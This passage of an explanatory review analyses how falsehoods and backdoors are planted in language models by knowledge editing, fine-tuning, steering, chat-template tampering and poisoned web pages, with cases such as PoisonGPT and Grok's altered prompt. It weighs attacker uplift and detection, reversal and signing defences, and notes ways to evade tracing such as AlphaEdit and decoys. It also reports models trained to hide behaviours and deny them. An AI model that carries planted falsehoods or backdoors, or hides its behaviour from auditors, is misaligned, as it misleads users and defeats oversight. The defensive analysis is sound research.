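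These success rates probably overstate how convincing an edited model would be in conversation. Chen and colleagues told the models to reply with a short phrase or a single word, so the models could not ramble, add a correction or retract the claim. Their questions about related terms tested only synonyms, so they did not show whether the model would draw consequences from the falsehood. Gao and colleagues found that when Qwen3-32B could reason first, ROME succeeded in planting falsehoods only 24.7% of the time on direct questions. In one case, after training on a false claim about who a man had married, the model recalled the claim, called it fictional and went back to what it had learned before.

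However, reasoning does not protect a model against every method of planting a falsehood. When Gao and colleagues trained the model on worked reasoning as well as final answers, it gave the false answer to 97.9% of direct questions and 83.0% of multi-step ones. They developed this training to help models learn real updates, and used implausible falsehoods because standard tests of editing contain them. The training requires more resources than a ROME edit, but the result suggests that methods that make corrections last will also make planted falsehoods last.

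Chen and colleagues also planted biased sentences, such as a claim that a poor performer in maths is female. After a ROME edit, Llama-3-8B gave the biased answer to 92% of direct questions about gender, up from 44%. A single such edit also made the model more biased on other topics, including race. Fine-tuning had a similar effect, while in-context editing had a much smaller one.

### Would anyone notice?

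Chen and colleagues checked whether an edit damages a model's general abilities by giving Llama-3-8B four standard tests before and after planting a falsehood. With ROME, its score fell from 62.4% to 61.1% on yes-or-no knowledge questions and from 35.8% to 35.2% on open knowledge questions. Its scores on mathematics and on judging whether one sentence follows from another barely changed. Edits that corrected errors had similar effects, so these tests could not distinguish harmful edits from helpful ones. Chen and colleagues concluded that the attack is highly stealthy.

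Mao, Lin and colleagues (May 2026) came to the same conclusion in *EditRisk-Bench*, but some of their results are evidence against it. They tested editing methods on planted misinformation and measured locality, the share of unrelated answers that stay the same after an edit. On Llama-3-8B, ROME reached 99.1% edit success but only 41.7% locality. Results for Qwen2.5-7B were almost identical, and Mistral-7B had 87.2% success and 50.3% locality. An edit that changes more than half of a model's unrelated answers hardly seems stealthy.

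Locality scores can be misleading, though. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* that the unedited Llama-3-8B agreed with the reference answers on only about a third of a widely used set of test questions. Even on that third, its wording matched the reference exactly just 0.5% of the time. Comparing an edited model with reference answers could therefore suggest heavy damage where there was none.

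This problem probably doesn't explain the 41.7%. Mao and colleagues also tested Knowledge Neurons, a method that failed to plant the falsehoods and left Llama-3-8B nearly unchanged, and its locality was 95.8%. If the test gave every model a low score, this one should have scored low too, so ROME must have changed many of the answers. Some of those changes may have been harmless differences in wording.

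The low locality and the steady test scores can both be right if the damage is concentrated near the edited fact. ROME's formula predicts this pattern, since the edit mostly changes values whose keys overlap with the edited one. Standard exams rarely cover subjects that close to the edit. Yang and colleagues found only minor side effects from single edits when they tested with unrelated questions, such as when a London clock tower was built. A company that screens a downloaded model with general exams could easily miss an edit, while a specialist who questioned it closely on the edited subject might notice something wrong. The claim of stealth also covers only a model's outputs, and a rank-one change can leave a recognisable pattern in the weights, as *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes.

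Only some of the results in *EditRisk-Bench* add support for stealth. In Mao and colleagues' own tests of planted misinformation, Llama-3-8B's scores fell by at most 1.3 percentage points after ROME edits. But their scores for biased edits match Chen and colleagues' to the second decimal place, including the margins of error, so they don't count as independent confirmation.

The 99.1% success rate also calls for caution. Before any editing, Llama-3-8B already scored 22% on giving the planted answers, compared with 1% in Chen and colleagues' test of common misconceptions. This suggests that the scoring was more lenient than in Chen's test. Another method, WISE, had perfect scores for success and locality on Llama-3-8B, but when Yang and colleagues let the same kind of model write freely, WISE succeeded on only 12.1% of their questions.

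Planted facts also had limited influence on the model's reasoning. In a separate test with multi-step questions, Llama-3-8B edited with ROME stated the new facts 100% of the time but reached the final answers that follow from them only 21% of the time, up from 16% before the edit. When the edits were based on real changes over time, the second figure was 46%. Mao and colleagues take this as a sign that models accept plausible updates more readily than arbitrary falsehoods. They may be right, but the questions about real changes were also easier. About three quarters of them needed only two steps, compared with 38% of the others.

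### From one model to others

A planted falsehood could spread further if models pass it on. *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2024) simulates a platform where AI agents from different developers talk in a shared chatroom. The attacker alters one agent's weights before it joins, because the platform writes all the prompts and the attacker can't use them to tell an agent to lie. Ju and colleagues first trained this agent to support its answers with detailed evidence, real or invented, and then used ROME to plant a false fact.

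In the standard setup, one altered agent and four normal ones discussed the fact for three rounds. Afterwards, the normal agents gave the planted answer to 42% of questions when all the agents ran on Vicuna-7B, 38% with Llama-3-8B and 51% with Gemma-7B. The training in persuasion raised the Vicuna figure from 23% to 42%, but added less than 4 percentage points for Llama and Gemma.

The normal agents also influenced the altered one. The altered Vicuna agent gave the planted answer 98.6% of the time on its own, but only 62.7% of the time after the discussion. Normal agents gave the planted answer less often in larger groups. When the discussion included only one normal Vicuna agent, it gave that answer 46% of the time, while the normal agents in a group of ten did so 29% of the time. Toxic versions of the claims, such as one that replaced a baseball player's sport with begging, spread much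 less, appearing in 15% to 18% of answers on the same set of facts.

Ju and colleagues' preliminary tests suggest that the normal agents were very easy to persuade. When told the false answer without any evidence, Llama-3-8B repeated it 76% of the time and Gemma-7B 96% of the time. With invented evidence, all three models repeated it at least 87% of the time. The falsehood therefore spread by in-context editing, as one agent's message became part of the next agent's prompt. ROME was needed only to make the first agent believe the claim without an instruction to lie, and any other way of getting a false statement into the chat might have worked as well.

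The effect on the normal agents was temporary because their weights did not change. It lasted longer if they saved the conversation and searched it when answering later questions. With ten passages retrieved from the saved chats, Vicuna and Llama gave the planted answer about 40% of the time and Gemma 51%, even after the altered agent was gone. All these agents were small models from 2023 and 2024 that could not check outside sources, and the platform had told them to discuss the exact fact the attacker had altered. Agents that can search the web, or that mention the subject only in passing, might spread the falsehood much less.

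## What do these methods add to what an attacker can already do?

In Ju and colleagues' simulated chatroom, any other way of getting the false claim into the conversation might have worked as well as ROME. Marginal uplift therefore depends on the attacker's alternatives:

uplift = best result with the method available − best result without it

In both cases the attacker picks the most effective method available, so even a very effective new method adds nothing if an older one works just as well.

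### Six routes to a false statement

The easiest way for an attacker to spread false claims is to ask a model to write them and then post the results. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* tested six chatbot services with requests for health disinformation. Claude and ChatGPT resisted every type of request, while Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini had substantial weaknesses. In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote nearly all the medical disinformation requested, and a version of GPT-4o available through Copilot wrote it in 35 of 50 cases. Newer models may refuse more often, but both DeepSeek models are open-weight, so anyone with a copy can keep running it without a company seeing the requests.

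An attacker who wants a chatbot to give false answers can change its system prompt, the instructions that an operator puts before every conversation. The change takes a few sentences of ordinary language and reaches every user of the service. But the attacker needs control of the service or some other way to add text to what the model reads. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* warns that false material could enter a medical chatbot through a plug-in or a search system without the user knowing.

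An attacker with no access to a service can publish false web pages and wait for chatbots to find them. A model may learn from these pages in training, and *Generative AI and health misinformation* cites work by Alber and colleagues showing that medical models are susceptible to this. But the attacker can't choose which pages a company trains on and may have to wait a long time for the next model. A chatbot that searches the web can pick up a false page much sooner.

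An attacker who has a model's weights can fine-tune it on false text. *Believe It or Not* (2025) did this with machine-written news articles, textbooks and academic papers that all supported the same invented fact. Each invented fact had several parts and was too complex to express in a single-sentence edit, so fine-tuning can plant a whole story, whereas ROME plants one association. Without extra precautions, the trained model tended to mention the planted fact when answering unrelated questions.

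Editing a model takes fewer resources than fine-tuning it. Youssef and colleagues estimate that full fine-tuning takes thousands of examples and changes every weight, while LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, takes hundreds of examples. The editing method ROME takes one example per fact and changes at most 1% of the weights. Changing ten facts in a Llama model with 7 billion weights took almost 170 seconds with MEMIT, a method related to ROME, and less than 7 seconds with MEND, although MEND first requires training a separate network to produce the edits. Steering a model also takes few resources.

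| Route | Access needed | Cost | Precision | Persistence | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for propaganda | An account or any open-weight model | Almost nothing | Any claim, but no effect on other people's chatbots | While the text stays online | Posts are public, and a company can see requests to its own model |
| False system prompt | Control of the service's instructions | A few sentences | One claim, but it may intrude on other topics | Until someone restores the old prompt | Staff can read it, users usually can't |
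| Planted pages | A website | From one page to millions | Best on subjects with few other sources | While chatbots find the page, or longer if a model trains on it | Public |
| Fine-tuning on false text | The weights | Often hundreds of examples or more | One claim or a whole story, with possible spillover | Saved in the model file | Hard to notice unless someone tests the right subject |
| Steering | The running model | A set of contrasting examples | A general tendency, with no chosen claim | While the software adds the vector, or permanent if someone builds it into the weights | Affects every prompt, so a repeated test may show it |
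| Knowledge editing | The weights | One example, seconds to minutes | One chosen fact | Saved in the model file | Hard to notice in general tests |

Someone who has the original weights can detect both fine-tuning and editing. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that comparing an altered model with a reference copy revealed even some small edits.

### When does editing beat the alternatives?

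Chen and colleagues planted falsehoods in five models by three of these routes, so their results allow a rough estimate of the uplift. Suppose an attacker can change the weights but not the prompt, and uses whichever of ROME and fine-tuning works better on each model. Having ROME as an option raises the success rate on direct questions by an average of about 20 percentage points over fine-tuning alone, both for common misconceptions and for specialist claims. Most of that gain comes from the two Mistral models, on which fine-tuning did badly, and ROME adds nothing on Alpaca.

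If the attacker can also control the prompt, these methods add almost nothing. In-context editing beat ROME in all but one of the comparisons, and in that one ROME was only 2 points ahead of fine-tuning.

Even the 20-point figure may be too high, because Chen and colleagues used light fine-tuning that changed only one layer. Gao and colleagues' heavier training was far better than ROME at planting falsehoods in a model that reasons before it answers. An attacker with the time and computing power for heavier training might not bother with ROME.

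People who share altered model files normally can't control the prompts that others write. But an open-weight model often comes with a chat template, a small script that arranges each conversation into the form the model expects. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) considers an attacker who alters this script without changing the weights, then uploads the file to a public site again. The attacker needs only standard tools and permission to upload, and any application built on the file inherits the altered script.

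Tampering with a template could make a false instruction last as long as the file does, which in-context editing normally can't. But an engineer who read the template might spot the change, and replacing it with a clean copy would remove the attack. Reading or replacing the template would not remove a falsehood from the weights. Editing the weights therefore seems to add most when the attacker supplies the model to someone who writes their own prompts and checks the readable files but can't check the weights.

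### The case that the uplift is real

Youssef and colleagues argue that editing is unusually attractive to attackers. The inventors of editing methods have published their code, and open-source libraries include worked examples that people with limited programming skill can adapt. An edited model is the same size as the original and runs at the same speed, so users can't tell from either that it has been edited. Youssef and colleagues also argue that an edited model behaves normally on everything except the chosen fact, although Mao and colleagues' low locality scores cast some doubt on that.

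The same methods can plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour only when certain words appear. BadEdit, an editing method designed for this, needs as few as 15 examples and two minutes, and the backdoor survives later fine-tuning. Youssef and colleagues give the example of a bank that uses a language model to judge loan applications, where an applicant who knew the trigger words could get a loan every time. A falsehood that appears only after the trigger words would also be much harder to find by asking questions, because the model would answer correctly until someone happened to use them.

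An attacker may also find it easy to get the model to victims. Sites such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, let people download a model, change it and upload the new version with a claim that it performs better. Youssef and colleagues point out that nobody verifies whether the new version came from the training its uploader describes. They imagine a model that would attract users because it summarises news unusually well, as advertised, but that also carries a few planted facts.

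Even if those users noticed a planted falsehood, they might not realise that someone had planted it. People know that chatbots make mistakes, so they would probably put a wrong answer down to the model's limits.

Much of this argument applies to any altered model. A sharing site that can't detect an edit can't detect fine-tuning on false text either, and users would excuse both kinds of error in the same way. Editing differs from fine-tuning in that it takes less data, time and skill. That matters for an attacker with very few resources, but LoRA has already made fine-tuning a small model fairly cheap.

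Youssef and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that editing damages a model too badly to be useful. Some single ROME edits made a model collapse, and long series of edits made models forget earlier changes and eventually become unusable. Youssef and colleagues reply that small changes to ROME prevent the collapses, and that researchers have seen most side effects only in ROME and similar methods. This reply is convincing for an attacker who wants to insert a single falsehood. It is less convincing for one who wants to rewrite a model's account of history, which would take many edits, because Yang and colleagues found damage after long series of edits. An edit can also fail even if the model remains usable, as often happened when Gao and colleagues let an edited model reason before answering.

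Others might object that most people use closed services such as ChatGPT, so altered open-weight models would reach hardly anyone. Youssef and colleagues reply that journalists and organisations with private data often prefer a model they can run themselves, and may pass its errors on to other people. They add that an employee with access to the weights could edit a closed model. Both points are sound, but they show only that some people are exposed, not how many.

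The last objection is that editing brings no new risk because unedited models are already biased and already produce misinformation. Youssef and colleagues reply that planted errors can be more targeted and more severe. Tests for bias and misinformation usually check for systematic patterns, which a model with one altered fact may not show. This is a good reason to think an edited model can be worse than an ordinary one, but it doesn't show that editing adds much to what an attacker can already do. An attacker could instead corrupt a model some other way, such as by fine-tuning it on a single false claim, and that model could pass the same tests.

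### PoisonGPT

In 2023, the company Mithril Security tried most of the steps in such an attack. Huynh and Hardouin explain in *PoisonGPT* how they used ROME to change one fact in GPT-J, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. When asked who first set foot on the moon, the edited model named Yuri Gagarin. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h", and described how a school might download it to build a history chatbot.

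They argued that safety tests would not have caught the change, because the original and edited models differed by only 0.1% in accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark. But ToxiGen tests how models handle toxic language, and a model could get facts wrong and still do well on it, so this result is poor evidence that the edit was hard to detect. Chen and colleagues' tests of general knowledge, which came a year later, are better evidence.

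The lookalike name was a weak disguise because only EleutherAI's administrators can upload models under its real name, so the trick relied on someone mistyping it. According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), people downloaded the model more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it. The model's page carried a warning that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but it didn't mention the false fact. Daniel Huynh told Vice that the people who downloaded the model probably knew about the edit and wanted to study it, and that probably nobody had used it in a product.

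Mithril also had a tool to sell, one for proving which data and code had produced a model. A spokesperson for Hugging Face called the company's framing an advertisement but agreed that the origin of models and data was a key issue. The demonstration showed that someone could upload an edited model without any check stopping them. It did not test whether the model would deceive anyone. Someone could also have uploaded a fine-tuned model in the same way.

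Attackers already use model-sharing sites to spread malicious code. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes model files that security researchers found on public sites, which ran such code as soon as someone loaded them. The sites responded with safer file formats and with scanners that look for dangerous code. The scanners don't examine how a model behaves once it is running, so a file with a false fact in its weights would pass.

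### Who could an altered model reach?

The people who could use these methods against users of a closed service are mainly those who run it and any intruder who gains access to its systems. A business that builds a chatbot on a closed model usually can't edit or steer the model, but it can write the system prompt. An insider who could edit the weights might well be able to change the prompt too, which is easier. Their reason to edit the weights instead would be that colleagues can read a prompt.

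An attacker without access to a model's internals may still be able to produce some of steering's effects. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, reproduced some of them with text alone. This worked almost perfectly for the language of a model's answers and less well for its refusals, but Akar did not test truthfulness.

People who run open-weight models are exposed directly, because they may download an altered copy. Youssef and colleagues divide the people at risk into four groups. They rate companies that build or fine-tune models as the least vulnerable, because these companies have the skills to avoid untrustworthy files. People who use open-weight models in their work are more vulnerable, and those who only read what such people produce are the most vulnerable. A journalist might use an altered model to improve an article and pass a false claim to millions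 of readers who don't know a model was involved. These ratings are the researchers' own judgement. They also rate the likelihood of an attack as high for all four groups, but give no data on how often attacks happen.

Some open-weight models are used where a lot is at stake. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios* notes that many hospitals in China have built DeepSeek into their clinical work. If a hospital downloads the model from DeepSeek and protects its copy, an outsider's edited version never reaches its patients. The risk is greater if the hospital chooses a specialised medical version uploaded by a stranger. Research on truth inside models would not help an attacker persuade a hospital to choose such a version.

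Ready-made steering vectors could spread in a similar way. In *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited eight open-source steering libraries and platforms and found that none had digital signatures or other integrity checks on shared add-ons.

### What attackers have done so far

The best-documented manipulation of a major chatbot's answers was a change to its system prompt. At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025, someone altered the prompt of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when someone asked about a baseball player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI admitted that the change had bypassed its prompt review process,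 Bloomberg Law reported in *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

xAI had blamed an incident in February on the same cause, The Decoder (2025) reported, and has since published Grok's system prompts. That July, Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed another directive, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

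Whoever changed Grok's prompt in May reached a large audience without using any interpretability research. But the instruction affected so many unrelated answers that users noticed almost at once, and xAI could reverse the change by restoring the earlier text. Editing a single fact in the model might have lasted much longer, but it would have been far less useful for spreading a political message to every user.

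Publishing false claims across a network of websites is a slower way to influence chatbots. The Pravda network, a group of sites that spread pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages, published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to an audit by the misinformation tracker NewsGuard, archived in the AI Incident Database. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. This suggested that Russia was "grooming" language models by flooding the web with text for them to learn from or retrieve.

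*LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticised that figure because NewsGuard had used obscure questions and had counted some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. The researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots in April 2025 and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited the Pravda network. Almost all of those citations came in answers to very specific questions that reliable outlets had not covered. The researchers blamed these gaps, which they call data voids, more than any successful grooming.

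Results look much worse when all the questions concern data voids. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index, which tracks disinformation online, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on such topics. Both models repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers, though many of the answers named the source or added a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 48%, which works out at roughly 20% and 34% of all their answers. The answers were also inconsistent. When the researchers asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had captured a certain Ukrainian village, its replies ranged from finding no evidence to stating the capture as a fact.

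According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), the think tank Demos examined how 3,000 answers from five models treated claims from one Russian propaganda group under EU sanctions. About one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, another 31% used them without mentioning their source, and 52% rebutted them directly.

Voters asking about an election seem less likely to encounter the covert sites. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, analysed 18,263 answers that four AI assistants gave about Latvia's parliamentary election. Sources owned or influenced by hostile states appeared in 34.6% of the Russian-language answers and 4.0% of the Latvian ones. But the Pravda network accounted for only 1% of these citations. Most were to open Russian state media and institutions, and the answers were generally factual. The share also did not rise before the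 election, so the researchers mainly blame how the assistants choose sources rather than a coordinated campaign.

These audits don't establish how much of the effect was deliberate, but they show that a false page can influence a closed chatbot, at least on an obscure subject, even if the page's publisher has no access to the model. Someone who edits an open-weight model can't directly reach the closed chatbot's users.

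Influence campaigns have mostly used chatbots as writing assistants. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes two campaigns whose accounts the company had banned. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the Russian campaign ran a fake research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the campaign's false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials.

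The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish articles and write pitches to editors, and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Its social media comments got little attention. OpenAI found that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and that AI made parts of the work easier. A truth direction would not have helped with the difficult parts, which were finding outlets, staff and an audience.

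In August 2026, OpenAI also described a Russian-linked campaign that built a website of copied academic work and seems to have reached fairly small audiences. In June it had reported on accounts, probably in China, that used its models to write comments and make images about data centres raising household electricity prices. But OpenAI can only observe what people do with its own services, so it would not see someone editing an open-weight model on their own computer.

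None of these cases involved steering or knowledge editing, and there appears to be no confirmed case of anyone using either to spread falsehoods outside a research demonstration. This is some evidence that attackers have found easier methods good enough. It is weaker evidence that nobody has tried, because such attacks could go unnoticed. The Grok incidents came to light through strange answers that thousands of people could see. If an edited medical chatbot gave one wrong answer about vaccines, a patient who caught the error would probably assume it was an ordinary hallucination.

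## Can tampering be detected, prevented or undone?

Suppose a hospital suspects that someone has planted a falsehood in its chatbot. Its engineers would want to know which fact changed and how to restore the correct answer. If they had kept a trusted copy of the original model, they could reinstall it without interpretability research. That research matters most to defenders who have no such copy, or whose model has had legitimate updates since they last trusted it.

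### Recognising an edited fact

In *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), Youssef and colleagues, who later warned about the risks of editing, proposed a way to detect it. They edited two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and asked about each fact in different words from those used in the edit. For each question, they recorded the activations at the last token and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. They trained a classifier on 126 facts, half of them edited, to tell edited facts from unedited ones. The main clue is that an edited model often gives the planted answer a much higher probability than it gives facts it learned in training.

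The results are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of edits caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The classifier scored 91% to 98% on ROME edits and 74% to 89% on edits by MEMIT, a related method that can change many facts at once. On MEND, which uses a separate network to produce its edits, it scored 54% to 81%. MEND also makes the model more confident about unedited facts, so edited facts stand out less.

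Adding activations to the output probabilities did not always improve detection. In the best case for ROME, the classifier scored 96.8% with activations alone, 96.4% with probabilities alone and 98.0% with both. In the worst case for MEND, adding activations lowered the score from 73.0% with probabilities alone to 53.6%. Much of this defence therefore needs only the model's outputs. *How to Make LLMs Forget* (2024) describes a detector for in-context edits that uses only the ten highest probabilities, which providers of some closed models have made available to users.

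A classifier trained to detect edits in one model also detected them in a fine-tuned version, with an F1 of 95% for ROME edits in GPT-2 XL. But the defender has to guess which editing method the attacker used. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that such detectors need training for each method and do not generalise well to new ones.

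The defender also needs a list of facts to check. If half the facts in the test set were edited, as in the training set, the best score corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 1.4%. An engineer who checked 10,000 facts looking for a single edit would get about 140 false alarms.

### Finding and removing an edit in the weights

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, a later paper from the same group, removes the need for the list. The researchers put an edited matrix into a model, fed the model five meaningless tokens, and trained the other weights in that layer until the model responded with the planted answer. After training on 600 examples, the model could produce the planted answers for edits that were not in the training examples. In the vaccine example, this method might produce "microchips" without anyone asking about vaccines.

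It would not reveal what the microchips were supposed to be in, though. A separate classifier predicted the relation, such as "is in" or "was created by", from the weights. With 30 relations to choose from, it was right 27% of the time for Llama-3-8B, compared with under 4% for guessing. All the example edits started from the same original model, so someone with a clean copy would probably have to train the decoder.

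Removing an edit turned out to need less information than identifying it. Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices, arranged from the largest to the smallest:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Here each σ is the size of a term, and each u and v is a vector of length 1. A ROME edit is itself a rank-one matrix, and it has to be strong to override the old fact, so it tends to show up in the largest terms. In GPT-2 XL, the largest term pointed in almost the same direction as the edit (a cosine similarity of 0.98). When the researchers deleted the 11 largest terms, GPT-2 XL again predicted its original next word for 94.5% of the edited facts.

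The next table shows how the results depend on the model and the editing method. AlphaEdit is a newer method that restricts its changes in order to protect the model's other knowledge.

| Editing method and model | Planted answer named | Original next word restored |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, Llama-3-8B | 96% | 80% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 63% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 55% |
| MEMIT, Mistral-7B | 66% | 75% |
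| AlphaEdit, Llama-3-8B | 3% | 64% |

An attacker could thus avoid tracing almost completely by using AlphaEdit, probably because AlphaEdit makes the model less overconfident in the planted answer. Reversing its edits in Llama-3-8B also required deleting 2,162 terms from each edited matrix, more than half of the matrix's terms. The last column shows the best result from trying many numbers of deleted terms. A defender who didn't know the original answers could not choose the best number this way.

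Reversing an edit can also remove the falsehood without restoring the truth. After one edit, Llama-3-8B described a Canadian singer as Belgian, and after the reversal it described him as American.

Deleting the largest terms removes every edit, including any updates the hospital made itself. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for undoing only chosen edits. Once a detector has found the suspect facts, the method learns which entries within the largest terms to shrink. The researchers made 100 edits to Llama-3-8B and reversed 50 of them. With ROME, the model's next word matched the original model's for 76% of the reversed facts, and 84% of the other edits survived. With MEMIT, which spreads each edit over several layers, the figures fell to 59% and 55%.

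Jiang and colleagues also used AlphaEdit to edit the suspect facts back. This worked equally well on the reversed facts and preserved more of the other edits (91% for ROME and 77% for MEMIT), although it usually preserved fewer on a second dataset. Defenders can therefore benefit from the same published tools as attackers.

These reversals work because the old fact is often still in the model. In *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026), the researchers looked for weights that all edits depend on. They trained a single mask on thousands of different edits. The mask sets 4.5% to 15.3% of the weights in an edited matrix to zero. On new edits by ROME and MEMIT, it made the original answer more likely than the planted one in 68% to 82% of cases. They concluded that an edit does not erase the old fact but produces an exaggerated signal that draws the attention of later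 layers away from it.

When Holmov and colleagues applied the mask before editing, the success rate of edits fell from 98% to 38%. An attacker who edits a downloaded copy could still leave the mask out. But a publisher could perhaps train a mask once and release it with the model, so that people could use it to repair suspect copies.

### What the original model adds

A defender who has the original weights can subtract them from the suspect ones. For a ROME edit, this leaves only the part that ROME added, u(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where k is the key for the edited subject. Multiplying by C, which describes how keys usually vary, gives:

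(new W − W) C = u kᵀ

Every row of the result is a multiple of k. In the earlier two-number example, the edit changed the rows (2, 0) and (0, 3) to (0, 0) and (1, 3), and C had no effect. The differences are (−2, 0) and (1, 0), both multiples of the edited key, (1, 0). The defender can then compute the keys for a list of possible subjects and see which one matches.

Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, used this approach to identify more than 99% of the edited subjects in Llama-3-8B. They then recovered the approximate wording of each edit by finding the prompts on which the model had become much more certain. The calculation requires knowing the formula used to make the edits, so publishing ROME and its successors helped defenders detect edits as well as helping attackers make them.

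Sun and colleagues, however, presented their method as one an attacker could use. In their example, a company edits a model to remove someone's phone number, and an attacker compares the two versions to find out whose number it was. To prevent this, the researchers propose adding decoys to the edit to hide its real subject. Someone planting a falsehood could presumably use the same decoys.

The hospital's engineers could restore the old weights without this mathematics. But by tracing the edit, they would learn what the chatbot had been getting wrong, and so which patients they might need to contact.

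### Steering a suspect model towards honesty

Some tampering gives a model a habit that it hides, rather than a single false fact. In April 2026, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* tested whether an honesty direction from a trusted model would still work on copies fine-tuned later. The researchers had Llama-3.3-70B play assistants that had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in code, and told it either to admit the mistake or to deflect questions about it. The direction v, which has length 1, separates the activations for the two kinds of answer.

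Their steering changes only the tokens that look dishonest. It measures how far each token's activations h lie along v, and calls this ρ. If ρ is below a threshold m, one version of the method moves the activations to a target value s:

new h = h + (s − ρ)v if ρ < m, and new h = h otherwise

The researchers tested this on AuditBench, a set of models that others had trained to have a hidden behaviour and deny it when asked. An AI investigator questioned each model to identify its hidden behaviour. The researchers summarise the result as an 80% confession rate, compared with 40% for an earlier honesty-steering tool. In the detailed figures, which are slightly better, the investigator found 83% to 91% of the hidden behaviours with the new steering, 35% to 39% with the earlier tool, and 42% to 44% with no steering.

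The last of these comparisons is direct evidence that this research can help defenders. The same investigator, questioning the same models, found about 40 percentage points more when it could write to their activations. The earlier tool made the investigator slightly worse, so the benefit depends on doing the steering well. The direction also came from the original model, so a company could extract it once and use it on later versions that it trusts less. In another test, fine-tuning on risky financial advice lowered a model's honesty score on MASK to 46%, and steering with the original direction raised it to 75–79%.

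This doesn't show that honesty steering would expose a planted fact. A model edited with ROME may treat the planted claim as true, so it may repeat the claim even when steered toward honesty. Holmov and colleagues' finding that the old fact survives is a reason to try, but the steering study did not test any models with edited facts. Steering also lowered accuracy on the MMLU exam, from 82% to 66% in one version and by only about 3 points in another. Either loss is easier to accept in an audit that lasts an afternoon than in a hospital that runs the steered model every day.

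### Protection without interpretability

A publisher can make tampering with a model file detectable without understanding how the model works. The publisher's software computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight changes, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that a download is identical to the published file. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models in April 2025.

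Signing detects changes equally well whether they were made with ROME, AlphaEdit or fine-tuning, and it also detects changes to a chat template if the signature covers that file. But a valid signature shows only who signed a model and that nobody has changed it since. The company behind PoisonGPT could have validly signed its model as "EleuterAI", so a hospital would be safe only if it checked that the key belonged to the real EleutherAI.

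Many models on sharing sites are modified versions, which the original publisher's signature can't cover. For these, a developer could publish a signed record of the starting model, the training data and the code, with secure hardware to confirm that this code ran. Checking the record would reveal an undeclared ROME edit, but finding false articles in the training data would still require someone to read the data.

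Hosting sites are well placed to do some of this checking because they often store both the original model and the modified one. A site could compare the weights and flag an upload that differs from the original by a rank-one change to a single matrix, which ordinary fine-tuning rarely produces. An attacker could make this pattern harder to detect by fine-tuning the model after the edit.

### Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act

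Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, their safeguards must include ways to prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as the poisoning of training data or pre-trained components. A downloaded model with a planted falsehood could plausibly count as a poisoned component. The article doesn't prescribe signatures, probes or any other specific technique.

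It applies only to high-risk systems, which include those for certain listed uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and AI in regulated products such as many medical devices. A bank that uses a language model to judge loan applications would have to comply. The rule normally wouldn't cover a general chatbot that someone asks about vaccines, or a site that only hosts model files. The duty falls on the provider of the high-risk system.

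The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for regulated products. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

### Who can use which defence?

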